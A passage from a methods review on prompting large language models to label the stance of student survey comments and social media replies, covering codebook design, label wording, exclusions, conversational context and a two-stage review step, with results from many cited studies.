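Sabbaghan and colleagues' rewriting works similarly, but it uses the errors on tweets of each stance only to improve that stance's definition. For four of the five models, this scored 1 to 5 points higher on one collection than mixing all the errors together. The definition of "against" mattered a lot for some models. When the researchers kept its original wording and improved everything else, the F-score fell by 9.7 points for Mistral and 6.6 for gpt-oss, but by less than 2 for Gemma and Llama.

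An analyst can do the same by hand. In the earlier example, a random sample of 250 comments contained about 50 complaints, of which the model would reverse about 15. Perhaps six of these use "hardly" or "rarely", and five report that one person did all the work. Two rules would cover these 11 comments: "Words such as 'hardly' deny the claim" and "A report that one student did the group's work is against the claim." The analyst should then measure the reversal rates on different comments, including praise, because a rule about "hardly" could make the model misread "I hardly noticed the workload".

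### Finding a stance in neutral comments

A prompt that asks for a stance can lead the model to find one where there is none. In Schmitt and colleagues' test on German tweets, Gemini with the simple prompt recognised only 37 per cent of the neutral tweets, and two thirds of the tweets it labelled negative were not negative. Adding a single neutral example to the prompt raised the share of neutral tweets it recognised to 51 per cent. With several examples, GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 52 to 74 per cent, but the share of positive tweets it recognised fell from 72 to 60 per cent. Because examples can shift the balance between labels, a prompt whose examples are all complaints may well lead the model to label too many comments as complaints.

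Student texts show the same tendency. In *LLM-assisted sentiment analysis for integrated computational and qualitative mixed methods education research*, Gonzalez, Fleming and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 8B label 535 student quotations about language and communication from a course in Japan. One student wrote, "I have experience in Tagalog and Spanish." The model labeled this positive, but the human coder labeled it neutral because the student was only describing their background. Cohen's kappa between model and coder ranged from 0.52 to 0.67 across three sets of reflections, even though the prompt included examples.

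The problem also affects labels that name a negative act. In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), three models sorted statements from software developers, and all three overused the label "Sharing Negative Feedback", in the worst case applying it 5.25 times as often as the human coders did. Adding examples helped only some of the models.

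A longer codebook doesn't reliably fix such errors. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude 4 and two other models detailed descriptions, examples and conflicting cases for nine codes, and found no statistically significant gain. The codes recorded whether a comment mentioned things such as particular lines of program code, so the result is only weak evidence about stance.

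### What the extra questions cost

Two fields in one answer add only a few words per comment, but the other forms use more tokens. When Sabbaghan and colleagues counted the tokens Mistral used on one collection, three examples raised the total by half, and reasoning nearly tripled it because it took two calls per tweet. Chain-of-Stance, an older method that needed about six calls per tweet, used 9.3 times as many tokens as the basic prompt and scored lower than it in 9 of 20 comparisons. These differences hardly matter for a few hundred course comments, but they do for millions of posts. In Huang and Wang's tests, reasoning also typically made a model several times slower, and in one case 54 times slower.

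Free-form answers create extra work. In the study of students in Japan, Llama 3 added greetings and commentary to its labels, and sometimes gave one quotation several labels or labelled part of the prompt. In the first set of reflections, 20 per cent of its labels had no counterpart in the human coding. Restricting the output to fixed fields prevents most of these problems.

Automatic rewriting has to be done only once, as long as the model and the material stay the same. ESPO's run on the tweets took ten minutes and about ten dollars, and Sabbaghan and colleagues' full method used 25 times the tokens of a single pass with the basic prompt. Sabbaghan and colleagues warn that a prompt tuned for one model or dataset may need tuning again for another, so a university that changes its model may have to repeat the rewriting.

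## Labels that state the polarity

A prompt can ask for the stance, but the model can report it only if the permitted answers include it. The four labels in the running example (Content, Teacher, Cooperation and Workload) name only topics.

### When no label fits

When no label fits a complaint, the model picks the label with the closest topic. In the earlier calculation for the comment about the silent groups, Cooperation had a score of 4 and a share of 92 per cent. If the university adds the label Other, with a score of 2, Cooperation still gets 82 per cent, because the comment is plainly about cooperation. If the university instead adds Cooperation criticised, with a score of 6, the new label gets 87 per cent and Cooperation drops to 12.

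Models often fail to use a leftover label, such as Other, even for the texts that belong there. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B sort 573 news reports of political violence in Pakistan into eleven kinds of event and Other. The model recognised only 42 per cent of the reports that people had labelled Other, and it labelled another 30 per cent as assassinations and 12 per cent as terrorism.

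The codebook defined Other mainly as incidents that fit no other category. Tai and Li specified that a report belongs there if it gives too little information about the perpetrator and the target, or if the event lies outside all the other categories. They also narrowed the entry for assassination, so that a body with bullet wounds counted only if the report indicated that someone had singled out the victim. On 1,045 new reports, the F-score rose from 42.9 to 53.5 for Other and from 72.5 to 77.1 for riots, although they had not changed the entry for riots.

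In the same study, the model also overused a catch-all label. The second codebook sorted politicians' statements about European summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and Descriptive, which was meant for statements that gave neither credit nor blame. Of the 70 statements that the model labelled Descriptive, 29 belonged elsewhere. One line of the codebook put sentences with "must" or "should" under Descriptive, while another allowed credit for future actions. After Tai and Li removed this conflict, the F-score for sharing credit rose from 58.9 to 65.3 on new statements, and the score for Descriptive fell slightly.

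A course survey has a similar problem with suggestions such as "Next year, please make everyone contribute", which a model could label as neutral unless the codebook covers them.

A rewritten entry may help only the model whose errors prompted it. Tai and Li used the errors of Google's Gemma 4 to write a new entry for sharing credit, and Gemma's score for that label rose by 4.4 points while Llama's fell by 2.9. They read five to ten misclassified texts for each kind of error before changing anything. They left one weak label alone because people had given nearly identical reports different labels, which no new wording could fix.

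### Three versions of the codebook

The simplest way to record the stance is to split each topic into a pair of labels:

The label "Cooperation praised" applies when the student reports or implies that students worked together, as in "We met on Mondays and shared out the tasks." The label "Cooperation criticised" applies when the student reports or implies that students did not work together, as in "Hardly anyone talked to each other" or "I wrote all four chapters of our group report."

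The comment "Nobody in my group ever wrote to me, which was bliss" fits the definition of Cooperation criticised, but the student isn't criticising anything. Models often follow a label's name over its definition, so "Students worked together" and "Students worked alone" would be safer names. They also avoid a "not" in the label.

The second version is the sentiment-aware prompt described earlier. It has separate fields for the topic and the stance, and it adds Other to the list of topics.

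The third version replaces the list of labels with questions:

> Does the student report or imply that students worked together? Yes or no.
>
> Does the student report or imply that students worked alone or hardly at all with each other? Yes or no.

Each topic needs two questions, because a "no" to the first could mean that the comment complains about cooperation or doesn't mention it. A single question such as "Is this comment about cooperation?" would bring back the original error.

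| Version | Choices for each comment | Requests for 300 comments | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired labels | one of 9, including Other | 300 | few comments under each label |
| Topic and stance field | one of 5, then one of 3 | 300 | a wrong topic leads to the wrong claim |
| Yes-or-no questions | 8 separate answers | 2,400 | wrong "yes" answers add up |

Paired labels also don't cover a neutral comment such as "The groups had four members" unless the university adds a neutral label for each topic, which brings the total to 13 labels.

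Splitting the labels makes the model's errors harder to measure. Suppose a checked sample contains 10 complaints about each topic, and the model recognises 7 of the 10 about cooperation. Its true recognition rate could plausibly be between 40 and 89 per cent. With a separate stance field, the analyst can pool the complaints about all four topics if their error rates are similar. If the model recognises 28 of the 40, the range narrows to between 55 and 82 per cent.

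Each additional yes-or-no question is another chance of a wrong "yes". If the model wrongly answers "yes" 3 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, a comment to which none of the eight questions applies will still get at least one label in 22 per cent of cases. But yes-or-no questions handle mixed comments easily. If a student praises the first month of group work and complains about the second, the model can answer "yes" to both questions about cooperation.

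No study described here tests all three versions on the stance of the same comments. For a few hundred course comments, the stance field seems the best default because it needs the fewest choices and only one request per comment. A model can still choose the wrong label when the labels state the polarity. Langer Research's model chose a positive code for "I think Texas public schools are declining" although a negative one was available.

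### One question per label

Wang, Wirawarn and colleagues (2023) tried several of these designs in *SIGHT*, a project on student feedback. They collected 15,784 YouTube comments on mathematics lectures from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort them into nine categories, including confusion, teaching method, personal experience and gratitude.

Their first prompt listed all nine categories and asked for the best one. Cohen's kappa between the model and the human labels was about 0.50. Many comments fitted several categories, and the model did not reliably apply the rules for choosing between them. The researchers then split the task into stages. The first stage covered easy categories such as gratitude, and later stages contrasted categories that the model often confused. This reduced the confusion, but kappa rose only to about 0.60.

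Finally, they asked a separate true-or-false question for each category. On 280 comments with human labels, kappa ranged from 0.32 for personal experience to 0.92 for gratitude, averaging 0.63 over the nine categories. Two people labelling the same comments reached between 0.74 and 0.95. The average is only a little higher than before, and the comparison is loose because a comment could now receive several labels, which removed the need to choose a single category. Labelling cost only about $0.002 per comment.

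It did not address stance, because most categories still named subjects. A comment counted as true for teaching method if it mentioned the teacher's instructional method, so praise for clear examples and a complaint about confusing ones would both count.

Separate questions can help more when the list of labels is long. Walshe, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration*, used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories. When one prompt included all the categories and their descriptions, the F-score was 4 out of 100. The researchers then asked about one category at a time and stopped at the first "yes".

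| Method | Seconds per message | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 categories in one prompt | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| One question at a time, random order | 42.5 | 58.4 |
| One question at a time, most similar category first | 18.8 | 68.3 |
| The same, but at most five questions | 3.8 | 73.4 |

The last method left 11 per cent of the messages without a label, and its F-score excludes them. An embedding model set the order of the questions. This would be risky for stance, because the question about praise might come first for a complaint. If the language model wrongly answered "yes", it would never reach the question about criticism.

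A codebook with 40 topics would have 80 paired labels, and a small model may fail badly with that many. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on party platforms, using 142 labels, some of which stated a polarity. The F-scores were between 14 and 21. In a sample of 62 answers from Mistral 7B, 45 per cent broke the rules for a valid answer, for instance by naming two labels. A course survey with nine labels has a far shorter list, and larger models handle long lists better.

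### Changing the words of a label

The wording of a label also affects the result, but the best wording depends on the model. *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (Alfayez and Binkhonain, 2026) tested this on seven collections of texts by and for software developers, including code reviews, app reviews and posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Each collection contained between 201 and 7,122 texts, which people had already labelled for sentiment.

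The researchers compared seven wordings of the same labels. The simplest was the original word, such as "positive". Others added the type of text, related emotions, or a long list of synonyms that ChatGPT wrote. They tested these labels with twelve embedding models, four entailment models, an older classifier that checks one label at a time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only generative model. The table shows F-scores for two of the collections. The embedding model shown is the one that did best overall, and its developers had already trained it on tweet sentiment.

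| Label, as worded for app reviews | Embedding model, GitHub comments | Embedding model, Stack Overflow | GPT-3.5, GitHub comments | GPT-3.5, Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | 60 | 67 | 73 | 72 |
| "An app review with positive sentiment" | 76 | 79 | 64 | 72 |
| The same, with "positive, joy, or love sentiments" | 70 | 73 | 82 | 74 |
| The same, with 26 words such as "glee" and "zest" | 45 | 48 | 40 | 75 |

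Naming the type of text and adding the word "sentiment" helped the embedding model on six of the seven collections. On the seventh, a set of comments from the issue tracker Jira, its score fell from 96 to 92. For GPT-3.5, a statistical test over all the collections found the original word as good as any other wording. Long lists of synonyms mostly hurt, perhaps because satisfied developers rarely express anything like "glee".

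The researchers then examined the errors that remained. They took the best combinations of model and label for each technique, along with each technique's best model using the original labels, and ran them on a test set of 1,917 texts. All of them misclassified the same 68 texts. People had labelled almost two thirds of these neutral. Alfayez and Binkhonain sorted the 68 by cause:

- In 41 cases, the right label was a matter of opinion.
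- Another 15 were "polar facts", which describe a good or bad situation in a neutral tone, such as "this doesn't work".
- Six involved polite phrases such as "Thanks!".
- Three involved irony or other figurative language.
- Three reported someone else's view, such as "I know many developers would like to have this".

None of these wordings settles how to classify polar facts, because "positive" and "negative" could refer to either the writer's tone or the situation described. A model given the label "Cooperation, negative sentiment" could therefore miss "Our group met twice in fourteen weeks", while the label "Students worked alone or hardly at all with each other" at least describes what the model should look for.

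The errors on neutral texts may have a second cause. In most of the longer wordings, the researchers defined neutral by denying both other labels, so the model had to handle a negation in the label. The negation can't fully explain the errors, since models that received the plain word "neutral" got the same 68 texts wrong.

### What definitions and examples add

Labels generally work better with a description than as names alone. Before their test with 77 categories, Walshe and colleagues had Mistral 7B answer yes-or-no questions about labels from four collections, covering news, encyclopedia entries, requests to a voice assistant and messages to a bank. Adding descriptions of about 50 words raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points on every collection, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Mistral wrote the descriptions after seeing a few labelled texts, so they also contained some information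 from those texts. The labels named topics and requests rather than stances.

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, tested whether three codebooks from experimental economics, written for human coders, also work as prompts for recent models. One is for separating promises from empty talk in players' chat messages in a game about shared money. The other two are for rating how many steps ahead a player is thinking. The table shows GPT 5.4's percentage agreement with the human labels.

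| Task | One-line definitions | Full codebook | Full codebook with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2 | 74.2 | 88.2 |
| Strategic thinking, voting game | 47.4 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| Strategic thinking, coordination games | 49.6 | 81.0 | 81.7 |

The full codebook added more than 30 points for strategic thinking, a technical concept with its own theory. For promises, which readers already understand, the long definitions added almost nothing, but 21 worked examples added 14 points. Praise and criticism of group work are probably more like promises. If so, a university would gain more from adding examples such as "We never missed a meeting" and "I wrote all four chapters" than from lengthening the definition of cooperation.

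Asking GPT 5.4 to reason did not make up for the missing instructions. In the voting game, reasoning lowered agreement by 11.5 points with one-line definitions and made no clear difference with the full codebook. Formatting changes had no consistent effect. Smaller models gained less from long instructions, and some did better with less background. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the texts on which two people had agreed.

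A model may already have its own definition of the concept it is asked to label. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) studied this in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, using nine models and several collections of comments labelled for toxicity, hate speech or offensive language. The definitions differed between collections. An insult to another player in a game might count as toxic but not as hate speech, which requires an attack on a group.

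The researchers asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and used embeddings to measure how close the explanation was to the collection's definition. Within a collection, models whose explanations were closer tended to label more accurately (a correlation of 0.41). Giving the models the official definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3 to 82.0 per cent. Prompts with definitions or examples corrected 34.8 per cent of the errors that models had made without guidance, and 20.8 per cent of those where the model had rated its answer as more than 90 per cent certain.

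The definitions did affect the models' labels, however. When the researchers supplied a definition from a different collection, the models flagged 7 to 12 percentage points fewer comments than people had with narrow definitions of hate speech, and 13 points more with a broad definition of gaming toxicity. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85 and 91 per cent throughout, so it could not be used to detect that the definition was wrong.

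These findings show that a model combines the definition in the prompt with the one it already has. They probably overstate how much models rely on their existing definitions, because some of the uncorrected "errors" may be texts whose human labels don't follow the official definition. One of the mismatched definitions gave slightly higher accuracy than the official one. The models tested also date from 2023 to early 2025, and GPT 5.4's large gains on strategic thinking suggest that newer models can learn an unfamiliar concept from a prompt.

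*The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), a plain-language account of the work, recommends checking a model's own definition before labelling and trying several wordings. A university could ask the model, "When does a student's comment count as Cooperation?" If the answer is that the comment has to mention group work, the university knows before labelling anything that complaints about group work will get that label too.

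### Exclusions are negations too

Many prompts now state when a label does not apply. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, each category has rules for "Yes", "No" and "Tricky" cases. The prompt template in *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) requires an inclusion and an exclusion for every code, and it treats a code as defective if it is so broad that it would apply to most texts.

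An exclusion such as "Do not apply this label when the student says that there was no cooperation" contains two negations, and the model has to combine them with a third in the comment, such as "hardly".

Halterman and Keith tested whether models obey exclusions by adding an arbitrary one to the codebook, which said that a category did not apply if the document discussed an elephant. They also added "And we also support elephants" to some documents. The model should reject the category only when the codebook contains the rule and the document contains the elephant sentence. It passed only if it answered correctly in all four cases, with and without the rule and with and without the sentence. Mistral 7B and Llama 8B did poorly.

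Mistral 7B also failed to follow an ordinary exclusion. In the codebook for party platforms, the label for support of the welfare state "excludes education", but the model applied it to a sentence in favour of more money for schools. It got the direction right but ignored the limit on the topic. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the elephant rule is deliberately strange, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current model would ignore a sensible exclusion.

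GPT-3.5 Turbo did not follow a similar restriction in the SIGHT project. The codebook allowed the label "gratitude" only for comments containing "thank" or "thanks", but the model also applied it to comments that expressed gratitude in other words. Rewriting the prompt did not help, but changing the label to "thanks" did. In the final version, the model only had to check whether the comment contained one of the two words. To identify non-English comments, Wang and colleagues had the model judge whether each comment was in English and then reversed the answer in software, so the prompt needed no "not".

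Tai and Li's results with Llama 3.3 70B are more encouraging. Their new entry for Other included an exclusion, which told the model not to use the label when another category plausibly applied. The number of riots that the model filed under Other then fell from 13 to 6 in the sample they had used to find the problems. But they added the two positive conditions at the same time, so the exclusion may not have caused the drop. The detailed codebooks that helped GPT 5.4 also contained rules for borderline cases, and Çelebi and Penczynski did not test those rules separately.

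Until someone tests exclusions on current models, it is safer to replace each one with an instruction to use a specific label. "Do not use Cooperation for complaints" becomes "If the student reports that the group hardly worked together, choose Students worked alone." Tai and Li did the same for unexplained deaths, which their revised entry assigned to Other instead of only excluding them from Assassination. This works only if the codebook has a label for the complaint.

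## Giving the model the question and the surrounding conversation

Even if a codebook has separate labels for praise and criticism, the model may be unable to choose between them from the comment alone. A student's comment "More group work", for example, could be either. Its meaning depends on the discourse context, which is the text around the comment, such as the survey question, the post it replies to, or earlier messages in the conversation. A rating the student gave with the comment can also show which label applies.

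### When the same words mean the opposite

The comments below are invented. The last two columns give one context in which each comment supports the claim "Students worked together" and one in which it rejects the claim.

| Kind of context | Comment | Supports the claim | Rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question | "More group work." | after "What did you like?" | after "What was missing?" |
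| Post replied to | "Same in my group." | under "We met every Monday" | under "Nobody ever turned up" |
| Earlier turns | "I don't believe that." | after "Our groups worked well", then "Mine never met" | after "Our groups worked well" alone |
| Rating of the group work | "You can't imagine what my group was like." | with five stars | with one star |

In the third row, a model that sees only the first post and the last message gets the stance backwards, because the last student is doubting the second student. *TruthStance* (Ameen, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar thread on the social network Truth Social. The first user argues that people should abandon the Democratic Party. A later comment seems to agree when read alone, but it replies to a second user, and reading that user's message shows that the comment opposes the first user.

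A rating helps only if it concerns the same target as the label. A student can give the course five stars and still complain about the group work.

The survey question is the easiest context to add, because everyone answers the same one. It takes one line in the system prompt, and the project can run each question's answers separately. However, none of the experiments below tests adding a question or a rating, and they mostly study replies on social media. In the Texas pilot, Claude Opus 4 had the question and still counted complaints as things that were going well.

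### Critical words that agree with the post

Berriche, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, labelled 43,305 French Facebook comments on links that users had reported as false. One link led to a story that identity cards would soon have to state the holder's religion. Two readers who believed the story and were angry about the supposed plan commented "This is completely absurd!" and "This is ridiculous". Their words alone seem to oppose the post, but both readers agreed with it. Another reader mocked the story without using any critical words, by writing that the cards would also list women's bust sizes.

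The researchers wanted to find "stopping points", comments that interrupt or challenge what others are saying, such as the one about bust sizes. These made up about 10 per cent of the collection. A model that mistakes shared outrage for a challenge makes the same error as one that reverses a stance, although "stopping point" is not quite a stance label. The table shows F-scores for finding stopping points. The context was the post, the article's title, the names of the website and the Facebook page, and the parent comment (the one being replied to).

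| Model | Comment alone | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no examples in the prompt | 39.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with examples | 53.6 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, no examples | 53.4 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, with examples | 62.9 | 55.6 |
| CamemBERT, trained on labelled comments | 74.7 | 78.1 |

Context helped the prompted models a little when the prompt had no examples and hurt them when it had some. The researchers suspect that the extra material diluted the relevant information. Both prompted models are small and date from 2024, so stronger ones may do better with context. CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, did gain from context, probably because it could learn from thousands of labelled comments which parts of the context matter.

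Most of that gain came from the article. CamemBERT scored 78.0 with the article's text as the only context, but 74.0 with only the parent comment, slightly less than with no context. Only a third of the comments replied to another comment, so the rest had no parent to add.

Even with the full context, CamemBERT often classified comments by their wording. It wrongly labelled 203 comments in the test set as stopping points, and 77 per cent of these contained critical words without challenging the post. Of the 157 stopping points it missed, 52 per cent contained no explicit refutation. One false alarm was an angry comment beginning "Nonsense!" that attacked the Turkish president rather than the post, which reported that he had encouraged a girl to die as a martyr.

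### The same replies with and without the conversation

In *Not All or None*, Xiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had five small open models label the stance of each reply twice, once from the reply alone and once with the whole conversation. The English test set contains 2,371 replies about Bitcoin, Tesla, SpaceX, Biden and Trump. The table shows the percentage of correct labels, and its last column gives results for the researchers' own method, which adds earlier messages selectively.

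| Model | Reply alone | Whole conversation | Selected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.7 | 40.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6 | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 59.3 | 54.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8 | 51.2 | 54.3 |

Including the whole conversation helped Llama considerably, made little difference to one Qwen model and hurt the other three. The researchers compared 29 combinations of model and material, counting each target separately and adding a Chinese collection, and the full history lowered accuracy in 14 of them. The results are weak in any case, because half of the English replies take no side and a model that always answered "none" would score about 50.

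Xiang and colleagues blame irrelevant messages. GPT-4o mini classified 27 per cent of the earlier messages in the English conversations as irrelevant to the target, and 55 per cent in the Chinese ones. But the results for individual targets do not fit this explanation well. The conversations about Biden had the highest share of irrelevant messages, 55 per cent, yet the full conversation helped three models and hurt only one. The conversations about Tesla and SpaceX had the lowest shares, 19 and 15 per cent, yet the full conversation hurt four models out of five. Relevant messages may do more harm, because they contain opinions about the target that a model can mistake for the writer's own.

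The selective method starts with the reply alone and measures how uncertain the model is:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each of the three labels. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, H is 0.39 (with natural logarithms), which is below the researchers' threshold of 0.6, so the software accepts the model's answer. If they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, H is 0.90. The software then goes back one message, extracts what that message says about the target and how the reply relates to it, and asks the model again. It keeps the message only if H falls, and continues until H is below the threshold or there are no earlier messages left. In 83 per cent of cases one step back was enough. When the researchers kept every message instead, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

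This method depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. A model would probably be uncertain about "I don't believe that", but it may classify "Great teamwork" as praise with full confidence, without using the complaint above it. The classifier in the Bangladeshi study, for example, was very confident even when it was wrong.

### Toxicity labels with the parent comment shown

The largest comparison is about toxicity rather than stance. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses 1.25 million comments on news articles, which crowd workers had rated without seeing what each comment replied to. Claude Haiku 5.5 also rated the comments and tended to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. For example, it called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

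Comments deeper in a thread address someone more often, so this bias distorted the measured trend in toxicity. The share of comments labeled toxic fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply in the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 points in Haiku's.

Showing the models the parent comment did not correct this, even though the parent makes clear that "you" is the person being answered. Among replies, the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's was 1.29 points per level without the parent and 1.59 with it. Claude Sonnet 5.5's gap barely changed, from 1.41 to 1.42, while Qwen2.5 7B had almost no gap without the parent and developed one with it.

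Context made people more lenient, while Haiku's trend became less accurate. A separate group of raters labelled 9,903 of the replies with the parent comment in view and called 1.2 per cent of them toxic, compared with 7.2 per cent for the original raters.

The pronoun explains only part of the gap. When Haiku saw each comment alone, changing "you" to "they" removed two thirds of the gap. When Haiku also saw the parent comment, changing the pronouns in both messages removed only a quarter, among replies where at least one of the two messages addressed someone. Haiku seems to have read hostility into the exchange itself, much as the models in the discussion study saw a need for encouragement in greetings.

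The same error could occur in a course forum. "Did you check the other channel?" is a helpful answer to a student who can't find her group, but a model biased toward finding conflict might count it as a sign of poor cooperation.

### Stronger models and longer conversations

Recent large models rarely confuse support with opposition when they have the conversation. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* tests models on 2,584 replies, each with its full conversation history, from the Chinese collection that Xiang and colleagues used. GPT-5.6 gave the opposite stance to 35 replies, Claude Sonnet 5 to 101 and the cheap model Qwen3.8-Flash to 462. Roughly 1,650 of the replies (about 64 per cent) take a side, so the models reversed about 2, 6 and 28 per cent of those, respectively. All three ran with reasoning switched off.

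GPT-5.6 still mislabelled a quarter of all the replies, but 620 of its 655 errors involved the neutral label. The researchers did not run the models without the history, so the test does not show how much the context contributed.

Longer conversations are harder for some models. GPT-5.6's F-score was 79.7 for replies with one earlier message and 68.2 for those with five or more, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell only from 74.8 to 70.1. The weaker Qwen3.8-Flash scored slightly higher on replies with five or more earlier messages than on those with one. The older models tested on *C-MTCSD* (2025), a collection of 24,264 labelled messages from the Chinese network Weibo, also did substantially worse on messages deeper in a conversation.

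A model can understand each of two messages without understanding how they relate. *MMDS-Bench* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 3,482 pairs of posts from the social network X, each a message and a direct reply, with at least one image in both. The models had to classify the reply, for instance as agreeing, disagreeing or asking a question. When the reply agreed with the message, the models answered "disagree" 39.6 per cent of the time.

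For 800 of the pairs, the models also had to explain the message, the reply and the relation between them, and other models graded the explanations from 1 to 5. When the final label was wrong, explanations of the message averaged 4.5 and those of the reply 4.2, but those of the relation averaged 2.2. Part of this gap exists because the graders knew the right label and were bound to mark down an explanation that argued for the wrong one. The high scores for the message and the reply are better evidence, because they make it unlikely that most errors come from misreading either one alone.

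Angry agreement could explain some of the confusion, as it does in *SPOT*. If one student writes "Our group was useless" and another answers "Disgraceful, nobody should have to put up with that", the second student agrees with the first, even though the reply sounds negative.

### When a model adopts the stance of the context

A model can also make the opposite error and give the reply the stance of the text around it. In one of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a model that had the whole conversation and reasoned step by step labelled a reply supportive because the conversation as a whole was.

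In *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, Nguyen and Kim (2025) had eight models label the stance of tweets, with or without a text about the target from Wikipedia or a web search. On tweets about COVID-19 measures, GPT-4o mini's F-score was 62.9 without the extra text, 9.4 points lower with Wikipedia and 11.8 lower with web results. The largest losses for any model were 15.7 points with Wikipedia and 18.3 with web results. When the researchers had the Wikipedia text rewritten to take sides, the largest loss was 27.9 points.

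The added text pulled the models' labels towards its own stance. Nguyen and Kim first had each model label the stance of the added text, then counted how often its labels for the tweets moved to that stance. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and collection, more labels moved towards it than away, and most of those that moved towards it were wrong. Performance still suffered when a step-by-step reasoning prompt instructed the models to use the information without adopting its stance. However, several models' F-scores rose with the extra text on tweets about American politicians.

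The kind of context also matters. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, added one piece of information at a time and counted how many labels each addition corrected and how many it made wrong. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-20b on 859 of the English tweets that Mohammad and colleagues labelled and on 3,046 German tweets about pandemic measures. The figures are percentages of all the tweets.

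| Added to the prompt | English: corrected | English: spoiled | German: corrected | German: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the target | 13 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Writer's own biography | 14 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Ten similar tweets by the same writer | 16 | 12 | no data | no data |
| Background to the tweet, written by GPT-4o mini | 17 | 14 | 6 | 13 |

Every addition corrected some labels but often made nearly as many others wrong. The generated background did the most harm. Averaged over four models, it lowered the F-score on all four collections of tweets, whether or not the prompt included worked examples.

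Adding the background mainly spoiled the labels of neutral tweets, which the model now read as taking a side. This explains why adding it worked so badly on the German tweets, 80 per cent of which are neutral. The model also over-reads when a prompt asks for a stance, but the effect is stronger here because the context supplies an opinion. The same could happen with a course survey if the prompt included the student's other answers. If a student complained about the workload and then wrote "The groups had four members", the model might read that as a complaint about the groups too.

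Beck and colleagues' target descriptions mostly helped, while Nguyen and Kim's encyclopedia articles mostly hurt. The descriptions were at most 200 tokens long and did little more than define the target. Length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Nguyen and Kim found no link between the length of a text and how much performance dropped. A short, neutral definition may give the model less opinion to copy.

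Selecting the context automatically also risks including poorly chosen posts, as happened in PolitiSky24. Context makes the input longer too. The English conversations in Xiang and colleagues' test contain 4.8 messages on average, so a model given the whole conversation has to process nearly five messages to label one. The survey question adds only about ten words.

### Marking the comment to label

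A prompt with context has to make clear which text the label is for. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, the software gave each speaker an identifier, kept the messages in order and marked the last one as the text to judge. The instructions said to use the earlier conversation "only to interpret the focus text". Ding and colleagues' prompt also specified whose stance to judge and towards what. For a course survey, the prompt could read:

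> Survey question, for reference only: "What was missing from the course?"
>
> Comment to label: "More group work."
>
> Decide whether the comment supports the claim "Students worked together", rejects it or takes no position. Use the question only to work out what the comment means. The question is not the student's opinion.

The instruction in the last sentence may not be enough by itself, since a similar one did not prevent the losses in Nguyen and Kim's test. Leaving out text that the label doesn't depend on is safer.

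If a comment is a reply, the prompt should include the parent comment and identify who is replying to whom. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Public perceptions of AI in healthcare*, gave their model separate fields for a Reddit post's title and body, the parent comment and the comment itself. The model's sentiment labels agreed with human labels on 85 per cent of 500 comments, but the researchers did not test it without the extra fields.

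A long thread can be split across several prompts. Ameen and colleagues had a model label each comment only towards its immediate parent, aiming to work out its stance towards the original post by following the chain. If the second comment opposes the post and the third opposes the second, the third should support the post. This works only if every comment in the chain takes a side, so the researchers left out everything below a neutral one. It can also fail if the third comment rejects the second's argument but shares its conclusion. Errors also accumulate along the chain. The researchers' best set-up labelled 83.6 per cent of the comments correctly, so if the errors are independent, all the labels in a chain of three are right only 58 per cent of the time.

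Other comments in the same request can also act as context. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* sent GPT-5.6 up to 100 numbered replies per request and told it to judge each one independently. Researchers who want to rule out any influence between comments can send one comment per request.

An analyst can check whether a model uses context properly with minimal pairs, which keep the comment the same and change only the context. The label for "More group work" should change when the question changes from "What did you like?" to "What was missing?" If it doesn't, the model is ignoring the context. "The groups had four members" should stay neutral under both questions, and also below an angry complaint from another student. A model that labels it otherwise is copying from the context.

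## Second readings and trained classifiers

Better prompts, labels and context help a model choose the right label the first time. A project can also accept some wrong labels and remove them in a later step, or train a classifier on its own labelled comments.

### Striking out wrong labels

In the two-stage method, a first call to the model assigns labels generously, and a second call reviews each label and can remove it. For the course survey, it could work like this:

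1. The first prompt asks whether the student reports or implies that students worked together. It tells the model to answer yes in doubtful cases and to give a short reason.
2. For every yes, the software sends a new request with the comment, the label, its definition and the reason.
3. The second prompt lists the errors to look for, and the model either keeps the label or strikes it out.

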